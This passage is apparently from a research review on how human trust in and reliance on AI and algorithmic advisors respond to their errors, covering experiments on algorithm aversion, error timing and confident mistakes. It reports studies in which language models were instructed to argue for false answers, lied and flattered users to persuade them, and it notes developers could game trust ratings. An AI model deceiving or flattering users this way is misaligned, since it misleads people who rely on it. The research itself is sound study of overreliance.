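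Patients who dose insulin differ from laboratory participants in many ways, including how much they have at stake. But Lin also found that the number of decisions can reverse the result within a single controlled experiment. When people made one decision, they held errors against the algorithm more than against the human, as in 2015, but the opposite was true when they decided repeatedly.

Both kinds of decision arise in practice. Each week the grocery manager decides whether to order what the system suggests, and if she behaves like Lin's participants who decided repeatedly, three misses will reduce her use of it only a little. Whether to renew the supplier's contract is closer to the binding choice in the 2015 study, and that one decision could end the algorithm's use even after hundreds of weekly decisions to follow it.

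### Advice from an algorithm that nobody has seen fail

In the 2015 paper, most people who had not seen the model perform chose it, as the table above shows. This supports Logg and colleagues, who object to the many writers who cite the paper as evidence that people generally distrust algorithms. Their 2019 experiments found algorithm appreciation. In the weight-guessing task described earlier, participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The same preference appeared when people forecast the popularity of songs and predicted how attractive someone would find a potential partner. Researchers in the field who were asked to predict the result of the dating experiment expected aversion.

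Nobody in the weight-guessing experiment saw the algorithm fail, and the advice was off by only one pound, so the finding is compatible with those of 2015. People may favour an algorithm at first and turn against it when they see its errors. But in earlier work by Dijkstra, which Logg and colleagues cite, people preferred a computer's arguments about logic problems to the same arguments from a person, and still preferred them after seeing the computer err.

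Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm still underused it, though less than the others did. The advice was actually the average of 415 earlier guesses, which is usually far more accurate than one person's guess, so under the error-variance formula it deserved much more than half the weight.

Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithmic advice weakened when participants were choosing between the algorithm and their own estimate instead of another person's. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The preference is likely to be weakest for someone like a grocery manager deciding between a system and her own expertise, even before she sees the system make an error.

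### Whether people blame whichever method is unusual

People may judge an algorithm's error harshly because using an algorithm is still unusual in many jobs. A familiar method's failure can look like bad luck, while a new method's failure can look like the fault of whoever introduced it. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested this idea in two experiments with 1,199 participants in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*.

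In one of them, 594 people read about a college that had used either a human admissions officer or a computer program for the past ten years. They read that about 85% of colleges used the same method and that replacing it would be slow and expensive. The state then tested either the officer or the program on the files of 100 former students. The task was to identify the 30 who had failed to graduate, and the officer or program missed 16 of them. Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how much it should worry the state. They also said whether the college should keep its officer or program, and which method the state should recommend for the next five years. The other experiment used a similar scenario about quality control for loudspeakers.

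Participants judged the algorithm's mistakes more harshly than identical human ones when humans were presented as the conventional choice. This bias shrank considerably or vanished when algorithms were presented as the conventional choice. The framing most affected participants' recommendations for the future, which were sometimes biased against the human who erred.

It is less clear that this is a bias towards the familiar. A method that most colleges have used for ten years has probably passed some tests, and Tariq and colleagues note that long use might suggest reliability. A participant who reasoned this way would be right to give one bad test little weight. The cost of replacing the method is another sensible reason to keep it. The experiments combined long use, popularity and cost in one description, so they cannot show which of the three mattered. Participants were also judging a story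 and could not gain or lose money by their choice.

Either explanation implies that people will forgive algorithms more as algorithms become ordinary. The insulin patients may be an early example of this, since the algorithm was already part of their routine.

### Replications and pooled results

The clearest direct replication of the 2015 result is Study 3b, by the same researchers. They ran it because some similar studies before Study 3a had produced weaker results, and they wanted to make sure that 3a was not a fluke. Cohen's *d* measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Converting the published test statistics gives a *d* of roughly 0.25 for Study 3a and 0.30 for Study 3b, for the difference between people who saw both forecasters and people who had not seen the model. The effect therefore replicated at about its original size, which was modest. The same conversion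 gives 0.83 for Study 1, the experiment with the weak student model.

The two sets of teaching notes reproduced the published figures for Studies 1 and 3b, which rules out simple errors of analysis but adds no new participants. Few other teams have repeated the studies exactly. In a conference poster, *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, Kilburn and Jackson (2025) reported that prior experience with a decision aid lowered people's trust in it, which is consistent with the original findings. But they measured trust, which often changes more than use does.

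Other experiments have found no general aversion to algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to judge answers to economic questions that supposedly came from human economists or AI chatbots, and they did not systematically favour the humans. Antoniou also reviews a study by Germann and Merkle in which people choosing between a human and an algorithm to manage investments cared mainly about returns. Antoniou's experiment did not show people a record of errors, so it concerns their initial view of an algorithm, not whether they would drop it later.

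Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also mostly concern that starting attitude. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), in *Psychological Bulletin*, covered 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans, and more strongly (*d* = −0.50). If this is right, errors matter mainly because they can make people doubt that AI is more capable, and a short run of errors could turn a mild preference for AI into a stronger preference for humans.

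The 2015 experiments fit that account only partly. Participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student as an individual but saw no such advantage when the task was to rank states. Yet the control group chose the student model more often than the state-ranking airline model (65% compared with 54%), although by that account they should have been warier of it from the beginning. The student model stopped being the more popular of the two only after people had watched it.

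Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effects from 136 studies with 119,358 participants and found that people were slightly reluctant overall to accept AI in place of a human (*d* = −0.15, 95% CI −0.22 to −0.08). At that size, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to an AI about 54% of the time. The effect was similar for attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17), and the reluctance has been shrinking.

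Individual effects varied very widely around the average, from −2.04 to 1.53. By the standard measure of inconsistency, about 93% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. Whether people accept an AI evidently depends far more on the task and the system than on any general attitude. Only 7 of the 287 effects that Li and colleagues pooled came from real-world settings, so the decline in reluctance is weak evidence about how people treat an AI system at work after it has made mistakes.

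## How the grouping, timing and obviousness of errors change reliance

To test whether a streak of errors reduces reliance more than the same errors would if scattered, researchers have to show some people errors in a row and others the same number spread out. Wang, Lu and colleagues did this with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Participants worked with an automatic system that made a run of errors early in the task, in the middle, late or not at all, while its average reliability stayed the same.

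People trusted the system less when its errors came in a run. The difference was clearest between people who saw the run late in the task and those who saw no run. Wang and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule, the tendency to judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end.

A streak of errors can therefore reduce trust in an advisor more than its error rate alone would. This may be reasonable, because an overseer who suspects that a system has broken should worry more about a late run of errors than an early one, since good results after an early run suggest that the fault has passed. The experiment also measured trust rather than reliance.

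### Runs of errors when money is at stake

People who had to bet on the next outcome paid much less attention to runs. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 participants 24 rows of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. For each row, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success, and one decision picked at random earned them £0.75 if it was right. Everyone saw the same rows, but some participants were told that the rows recorded an AI model's predictions of stock prices, some that they recorded a person's predictions, and the rest that they came from rolling dice.

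The number of failures strongly affected reliance. In the 810 responses analysed, people relied on the AI about 80% of the time when it had mostly succeeded and slightly more than 20% of the time when it had mostly failed. Averaged person by person, the gap was 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the human and 30 for the dice. The small difference between the AI and the human was statistically significant in a model that used every decision, but not in a simpler test of each person's average.

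Herold and colleagues found that whether successes came early or late made almost no difference to how often people relied on the AI or the human. They compared sequences that began with a run, such as five failures and then a mixture, with the same sequences reversed. With dice, people were 14 points less likely to expect a success when the successes had come late, apparently because they thought a failure was due.

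The paper does not report the average effect for runs of failures separately, but for the AI it must have been close to zero. Half of the pairs contained runs of successes and half contained runs of failures, and the AI's average effect was close to zero both across all the pairs and for the runs of successes alone.

Two differences could reconcile this with the CAPTCHA experiment. Wang and colleagues' participants experienced the errors one at a time, whereas Herold and colleagues showed each row all at once, which makes the failures easy to count. Mood may also affect bets for money less than ratings of trust.

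A streak could still reduce reliance if people count failures but consider only recent results. The grocery manager's three misses barely change her system's two-year record. If she considers only the last eight weeks, though, the system was wrong at least 38% of the time.

After the 24 rows, Herold and colleagues told participants how many of their bets had been right, then had them choose between an AI and a human for one last row. The researchers had arranged the outcomes so that the most common answers were mostly right for some participants and mostly wrong for others. Among participants who had been betting on the AI, 65% stayed with it after mostly good results and 47% after mostly bad ones. Among those who had been betting on the human, 25% and 12% stayed with the human, respectively. The drop was 18 percentage points for the AI and 13 for the human, a difference well within the range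 of chance. Participants were reacting to their own poor results and not directly to the AI's, but they showed no sign of blaming the AI more than the human.

### Early and late errors

An error should reduce an overseer's confidence more early on, when she has seen few good results to weigh against it. Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, found this pattern in two experiments. A large error soon after people started using a predictive algorithm substantially and persistently reduced their reliance on it, while one after long use had a smaller, temporary effect. Timing mattered little when people had more control over how they used the predictions.

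Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, got a milder result. They had 208 people judge 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing an AI's advice. Reliance fell significantly after an early error but not after a late one, while trust fell after both. Trust and reliance recovered even when the error came early.

The two studies agree that early errors affect behaviour more than later ones, but disagree about how long the effect lasts. The disagreement matters for a new advisor that has bad luck in its first weeks. If Kim and colleagues are right, people may keep underusing it long after its record improves. If Kahr and colleagues are right, a few more good forecasts will repair the damage, provided the overseer keeps looking at them. Participants in the legal experiment saw advice on every case whether they wanted it or not, but a manager who has cancelled her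 contract no longer sees any.

Two other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *When the AI is wrong*, Mesters had 197 people estimate what percentage of the pixels in a picture were orange, as part of a simulated job at a chemical plant. The AI assistant gave faulty advice on 10% of trials. Participants rated it as less trustworthy when its errors came late than when they came early, but the timing did not significantly change how much weight they gave its advice. Mesters suggests that many participants may not have noticed the errors.

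*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) varied how serious an error was and when it came. The 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. An AI classifier labelled 14 images and made one mistake or none. The mistake was always a false alarm, with something harmless flagged as dangerous, and it came on the first image, on the last or at random in between.

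Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came on the last image, compared with 3.35 for a mild error in the same place. "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one," one participant wrote.

These effects are modest. The published test statistics imply that timing accounted for about 6% of the variation in trust that the other factors left unexplained, and severity for about 1%, although the paper lists 4% for both. The figure for timing also includes people who saw no error. When Freel and colleagues excluded them, the effect of timing was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the extra loss of trust from errors that were both late and severe was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

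The study is also weak evidence that the stakes matter. Compared with no error, late, severe errors significantly lowered trust in the military task, by 0.85 points. The drop in the social media task was 0.55 points, which could have been chance. But each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size, and the two tasks did not differ significantly overall.

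The findings on timing probably seem to conflict because the researchers measured at different points. Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, at the end. By then, people who had seen an error on the first image had since seen 13 correct answers, while those who had seen it on the last image had seen none, so the study compared an old error with a recent one. Kim and colleagues, like Kahr and colleagues, tracked what people did after the error. Early errors may therefore change behaviour more, while recent errors lower trust ratings more. Freel and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit the second effect by arranging for each session to end with good performance, which would raise trust without making the system more accurate.

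### Recovery after one bad forecast

In their flood-protection game, Leffrang and colleagues gave all 87 participants the same advice, but 42 believed it came from an algorithm and 45 believed it came from a human expert. The first-round forecast was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money. The advice in the other nine rounds was good.

Leffrang and colleagues expected the algorithm to lose more influence than the expert after the bad forecast, but the change in the weight of advice from the first round to the second differed by only 0.007 between the groups. They acknowledge that the experiment was too small to establish whether the algorithm lost more. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.28, and the average weight in the whole experiment was only 0.36, so the data are compatible with either a severe extra loss of influence for the algorithm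 or no extra loss.

The evidence on recovery is somewhat better. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight of advice rose 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert, or 0.32 more after adjustment for participants' initial expectations. Only the adjusted figure is significant at the 5% level. Participants had not expected more of the algorithm at the outset, so Leffrang and colleagues suspect they were sceptical at first and then persuaded by good forecasts.

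Two features of the game may have helped the algorithm. Participants saw the advisor's average error over the last 34 periods beside every forecast, so they could compare the bad forecast with a longer record. They also had to look at the advice in every round. Nobody played a version without the bad forecast, so the experiment cannot show whether the algorithm ended up with less influence because of it.

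People seem to tolerate errors better as they grow familiar with a system, though this tolerance is not always appropriate. This is the overall finding of Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks and shorter experiments on legal cases. First experiences could also set people's behaviour for a while, so they used the advice too much or too little after its quality changed.

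### Obvious errors and failures at easy tasks

An overseer can only react to an error she recognises. Müller-Trede and colleagues define a *blatant* mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. In four experiments, people were less likely to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make such mistakes. Blatant mistakes reduced reliance more than equally wrong but less obvious ones, both with a statistical model that made numerical estimates and with a language model that answered reasoning problems.

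In the two experiments that compared human and algorithmic advisors, participants avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same one. Blatant mistakes also seem to have contributed to the aversion in a direct replication of an influential earlier study. Some of the apparent intolerance of algorithms may therefore be a general reluctance to take advice from any advisor, human or not, that has just made a blatant mistake. This reluctance would still affect algorithms more in practice if more of their mistakes are ones that no competent person would make.

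Whether this reluctance is sensible depends on what the overseer can do about the errors. If she must accept all of the advice or none of it, an obvious error does as much harm as a hidden one of the same size, and she should weigh them equally. If she can overrule the advisor case by case, obvious errors do the least harm because she will catch them. If a grocery system recommends 40,000 lettuces for a shop that needs 400, the manager will correct the order, but she may well accept a recommendation of 520. However, an absurd answer can also suggest that the advisor has misunderstood the task and is making other mistakes that she can't see.

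Failures at easy tasks might be especially damaging for the same reason. Current AI systems can fail at things people find easy while succeeding at things people find hard, a pattern known as the *jagged frontier*. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether easy failures reduce reliance more, using 577 people and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at the simplest or the most complex one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

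More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams the tool failed at made little difference. People bid an average of 23 cents after failures at simple diagrams and 25 after failures at complex ones, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.161). Failures at simple diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI in general significantly more, another case in which attitudes changed without a matching change in behaviour.

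This is compatible with the work on blatant mistakes. Participants saw a sketch of the intended diagram beside the tool's attempt, so failures on complex diagrams were about as easy to notice as failures on simple ones. Anthis and colleagues also hold this view. People seem to rely less on an advisor when they can tell it is wrong, and task difficulty matters mainly when it affects how easily they can tell.

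The bids also fell surprisingly little. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. Participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have bid less because they doubted their own ability. Expecting to write usable instructions only 60% of the time would explain their 27-cent bid after one error, but they should then have bid 15 cents after five errors, not 21. Anthis and colleagues' participants may have had good reason to hold on to what they already believed about AI, since ten diagrams are a small sample, but on average they were slow to give up on a tool they had seen fail half the time.

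### Errors made with high confidence

The experiment that comes closest to testing a calibrated advisor suggests that confident errors do lasting damage to users' trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people played a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, the system's answer and its stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and then learned whether they were correct. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers.

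In its normal mode, the system was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. One group saw only this mode. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers in a row with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal answers. The group that saw the confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the other group. After the errors, they also earned less, about 4.0 cents a question instead of 5.2, although the system had returned to its normal mode.

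Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the length of the run:

| Confidently wrong answers in a row | Average bet soon afterwards (up to question 40) | Average bet later (after question 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents |

Bets fell after a single confident error, but the drop could have been chance. A run of three errors lowered bets significantly, and runs longer than five lowered them no further. Earnings kept falling, however, from 4.0 cents a question after five errors to 3.7 after seven and 2.9 after nine. Bets hardly recovered even after question 40, at least 20 questions after the run had ended. No group saw the same confident errors spread out, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a run from the effect of the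 number of errors.

In a version with mathematics and trivia questions, where the system made confident errors on only one type, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and also by 0.53 cents on the other. A grocery manager who reacted the same way to confident but wrong forecasts for fish would also trust the forecasts for bread less.

Participants had good reason to react at first. In normal mode, every answer with a confidence above 55% was right, so five wrong answers at 70% or more clearly showed that something had changed. Some lasting caution was also reasonable, because a fault that has occurred once may occur again. Misleading confidence did harm even when the answers were correct. After another group saw five correct answers with confidence between 10% and 40%, its earnings fell to 4.2 cents a question, though its bets were less affected.

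Dhuliawala and colleagues call the normal mode calibrated, but it was never wrong at 80% confidence, and a strictly calibrated system sometimes would be. No group therefore saw a system that made high-confidence errors as often as its stated confidence implied.

Results from the group that saw only normal answers suggest that a run of errors need not ruin people's confidence in the system when those answers are marked as doubtful in advance. At a 30% error rate, a series of 60 answers has about a 69% chance of containing three wrong ones in a row. Many of these participants must have seen such a run, always with stated confidence of 55% or less. Yet as a group they learned to bet more as the game went on, and they bet more accurately. They could make money from a doubtful answer by betting that it was wrong, so their bets do not show that they would have kept following the system through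 a streak.

### Low reliance that only looks like a reaction to errors

Researchers can also mistakenly find a reaction to errors when there is little or none. Kovach and colleagues had 377 people judge from 160 photographs whether the person shown was over 21. In each round, participants stated a probability, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time, compared with 62% for participants' first judgments and 66% for their revised ones. Most participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI more.

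Participants didn't learn the person's age before moving on to the next photograph, so the researchers looked for cases where the AI must have *seemed* wrong because it contradicted a belief the participant was almost sure of and the participant barely changed that belief. There was some sign that people revised their beliefs less on the next task after an apparent mistake, as they would if the mistake had put them off the AI's advice.

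But stubborn people produce more apparent mistakes by this definition, because they rarely revise their answers. For example, two participants might never react to anything the AI has done before, with one revising her answer on 5% of tasks and the other on 40%. If the AI contradicts each of them 100 times, the first ignores it 95 times and the second 60 times, so most of the ignored contradictions belong to the first. A researcher who pools the two would find that they revise on about 19% of the tasks that follow an ignored contradiction and about 36% of those that follow an accepted one, entirely because of their different revision rates.

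The circumstances of the next task can similarly distort the apparent effect of an error. People barely changed their answers when the AI confirmed a firm belief, so a participant who was sure about two photographs in a row would often keep the second answer regardless of what had happened on the first. Once Kovach and colleagues added statistical controls, the link between an apparent mistake and reliance in the next round was close to zero.

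Experiments that assign errors at random avoid this problem, because stubborn and flexible users are equally likely to see them, but records of everyday use don't. For example, the supplier of the grocery system might find that managers who overruled it last week are less likely to follow it this week, and conclude that last week's forecasts made them less willing to rely on it, when many of those managers may overrule it every week.

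## What happens when users cannot see the errors

In most of the experiments described so far, participants found out when the advisor was wrong. Many users of AI systems don't, and errors they don't notice give them no reason to stop using the advisor. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by having people talk to an AI advisor that, in some conditions, was wrong every time. They varied the advisor's accuracy, not its calibration.

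### An advisor that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother or rougher than the ball. The questions were tricky, and in the first two experiments participants got about half of them right.

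Participants then discussed five of the questions with the advisor in text chats of up to five minutes, answering again after each chat. The first four chats gave the advisor a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none. Some participants saw the correct answer after each chat and some did not. In the fifth chat the advisor always argued against the participant's original answer. The shares who ended up adopting its answer in the first three experiments were:

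| Experiment | Participant's original answer to the final question | Correct answers shown? | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, four errors in a row did not detectably reduce the advisor's influence. In Experiment 3, the always-wrong advisor persuaded more people than the always-right one (48% compared with 38%), though that difference could easily be due to chance. With feedback, a bad record greatly reduced the advisor's influence. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways, but Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback and found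 the same pattern.

The 61% who switched in Experiment 1 may have had good reason to, even though they had just seen the advisor corrected four times, because the researchers chose a final question that each participant was unsure about. Average confidence was 21%, half the original answers were wrong, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of people would have switched by chance. If a participant started out believing that such advisors are right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, four errors would lower her estimate to 8 ÷ 14, or 57%, by the beta-binomial rule. That is still better than a guess. In Experiment 3, where people were confident in a correct answer, only 21% gave it up to an advisor with the same record.

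The 67% in Experiment 3 all abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. They had just seen the advisor answer four out of four questions correctly, including two that they had confidently answered wrong. On that evidence, the advisor was more likely than they were to be right, and only the experimenters knew that its next answer would be false.

Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on AI advisors starts high and then falls rather than grows. People did adopt the AI's answer in most of the first chats, which supports the first part of this conclusion. But in Experiment 3, the advisor with a perfect record persuaded 67% of people who could see that record and 38% of those who could not. With about 50 people in each group, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback seems able to increase reliance on a good advisor as well as reduce reliance on a bad one, at least when people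 start out sure of themselves.

Participants had to talk to the advisor five times, whatever they thought of it, so the experiments measure how easily it persuaded people once they were talking to it. Outside the experiments, someone who distrusted a chatbot might never start talking to it.

### Judging an advisor by whether it agrees

People without feedback can still compare the advisor's answers with their own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that this can work quite well. They had 46 people judge which of two briefly flashed boxes contained more dots, then hear the opinion of one of four recorded advisors. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. All four said they were sure on half of the trials, but one advisor in each pair was never wrong when she was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated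 to her accuracy. Participants gave more weight to the more accurate advisors and to those whose confidence was informative, even if they never learned the correct answers.

Pescetelli and Yeung call the informative advisors calibrated, and their experiment is one of the few to vary calibration separately from accuracy. They use the word more loosely than to mean that stated probabilities match frequencies, since these advisors said only "I'm sure" or "I think".

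Some arithmetic shows why comparing answers works. On a question with two possible answers, if a person is right with probability a, an advisor is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they will agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. On questions where she is 95% likely to be right, the figures are 77% and 59%, so she can judge an advisor better by agreement on those questions. But if she is right only half the time, she will agree with any advisor half the time, however accurate it is.

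Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that participants could not use agreement to tell a perfect advisor from a useless one. Each participant had answered all four confidently, two correctly and two wrongly, and in every group the advisor agreed with her twice and disagreed twice. The result without feedback is therefore close to a worst case, because people whose confident answers are usually right could learn more from whether an advisor agrees with them.

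Participants still showed some ability to notice when the advisor was wrong. In the first four chats of Experiment 3, when participants who got no feedback disagreed with the advisor, it won 81% of the arguments in which it defended the truth and 48% of those in which it defended a falsehood. But people who had resisted a false claim relied on the advisor just as much on the final question. In Experiment 2, participants with the always-wrong advisor rated it as wrong more often than participants with the always-right one did (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed it equally often. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was bad.

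Judging by agreement can also make people drop an advisor that is more accurate than they are. Suppose the grocery manager never saw the sales figures. She is right 65% of the time and her system 80%, so if their errors are independent, they will disagree on 41% of forecasts. If she counts every disagreement as the system's mistake, she will put its accuracy at 59%, conclude that it is worse than she is, and give a higher rating to a system that shares her mistakes. But the system would be right in 28 of every 41 disagreements.

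People seem to judge machine learning models by how often the models agree with them. In an experiment reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet their dates again. They had a model's help but no information about its accuracy. The first 20 cases were ones where most people feel confident, and the model gave the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. This rate of agreement significantly affected how much participants relied on the model in the next ten cases. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that would compensate for them. An advisor can therefore lose users by disagreeing with them, even when they cannot see its errors.

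### Why conversation can outweigh a bad record

Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only one line stating which answer the AI thought correct. These hints persuaded 17% of people on the final question, compared with 42% for conversations. A good record also made hints more persuasive. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from an always-right source, and 6% followed one from an always-wrong source. On the main measure, a good record did not help significantly more in conversation than with hints. Conversation seems to add persuasive force beyond what people have learned from the record.

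When an advisor gives only a hint, people can judge it only by its record. In a conversation it also gives reasons, but someone who knows little about the subject can't easily tell good reasons from bad ones. The AI advisors made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the chats in which the advisor's record could not affect the comparison. They estimated that people who were 50% confident were about as easy to talk into a falsehood as into the truth. The truth had an estimated advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident, but people mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of.

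*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made people rely less on the wrong ones. The review *Why we believe chatbots* attributes much of the trust in chatbots to their fluency and apparent confidence, which users take as signs of competence.

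Flattery may also help AI advisors persuade people. Jones and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When an advisor flattered a participant who disagreed with it, the odds that it would persuade them were 1.55 times as high. When the flattery came in the advisor's first message, the odds were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. That makes it less likely that the models were just flattering people who had already changed their minds, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the link may not be causal. Flattery is also not essential. GPT-5, used in Experiment 4, flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, used in the earlier experiments, and it was still very persuasive.

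Participants were also poor at working out why the advisor was wrong. After Experiment 1, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that its false statements were honest errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the always-wrong advisor, the averages were 5.7 for honest errors and 5.9 for instructions. The second explanation was correct, because the researchers had assigned the model its answers and authorised it to lie. But the advisor would have given the same wrong answers and the same plausible arguments in either case. To tell the two apart, participants would have needed to know that the model could answer correctly when nobody told it otherwise. The difference matters because an advisor that is bad at physics may be good at tax law, but one working against the user is not safe on any subject.

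The results also apply less to ordinary use because the models were told to argue for an assigned answer. A chatbot that is honestly mistaken might hedge, or change its answer when questioned. These models rarely conceded, although one false answer was so hard to defend that they did so in 54% of the conversations about it. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5. The participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and nobody in any of the four experiments was paid for correct answers. Higher stakes might have made participants more careful.

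### AI and human advisors compared

In Experiment 4, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone received feedback, and the advisor had been right either always or half the time. Across all five chats, people ended up with the advisor's answer 83% of the time when the advisor was the AI and 65% when it was a human. These figures measure persuasion rather than trust, and they include chats in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start.

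These results don't show that people prefer advice because it comes from a machine. Nobody told participants whether their advisor was a person or an AI, and those talking to a person were about evenly split on whether it was an AI. The human advisors also had to defend assigned answers on subjects they often knew little about, and one told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Even when assigned a true answer, the human advisors said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

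On the final question, 90% of people adopted the AI's answer if it had always been right and 55% if it had been wrong twice. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. Visible errors therefore reduced the AI's influence far more, as the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion would suggest. But the AI started with more influence, and after two errors in four answers it was still about as persuasive as a human who had made none.

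### Overreliance on chatbots in other experiments

People also follow wrong answers from chatbots when consulting them is optional. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to give the wrong answer about half the time. People who consulted it followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Participants working alone solved 46% of the problems. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They were also 12 points more confident overall than those working alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

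Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance *cognitive surrender*. But with the chatbot's right and wrong answers weighted equally, people who had it solved about 51% of the problems, slightly more than people without it. They relied on it too much in individual cases, but a chatbot that was wrong half the time did them no harm on average, because their own answers were wrong slightly more often. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the research from the school where both researchers work, accepts that deferring to AI can be rational when the AI is more accurate.

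In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%). They had become more selective but had not given up on the chatbot, and they still accepted most of its wrong answers. The experiment introduced pay and feedback together, so it cannot separate their effects.

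People can miss a chatbot's errors even when they have the means to check its answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's replies while people worked on realistic tasks with a search engine on the same screen. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the 77 participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who over-relied most tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start without understanding the task. Some hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people fail to fact-check answers that confirm what they already believe, so errors in those answers would be the least likely to come to light.

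Expertise does not always keep people from following wrong advice, and the format of the advice can make a large difference. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians working on radiology cases followed 25% to 31% of a model's wrong diagnoses when it gave its standard output, and 63% to 80% when it gave a differential diagnosis, which lists several possible conditions.

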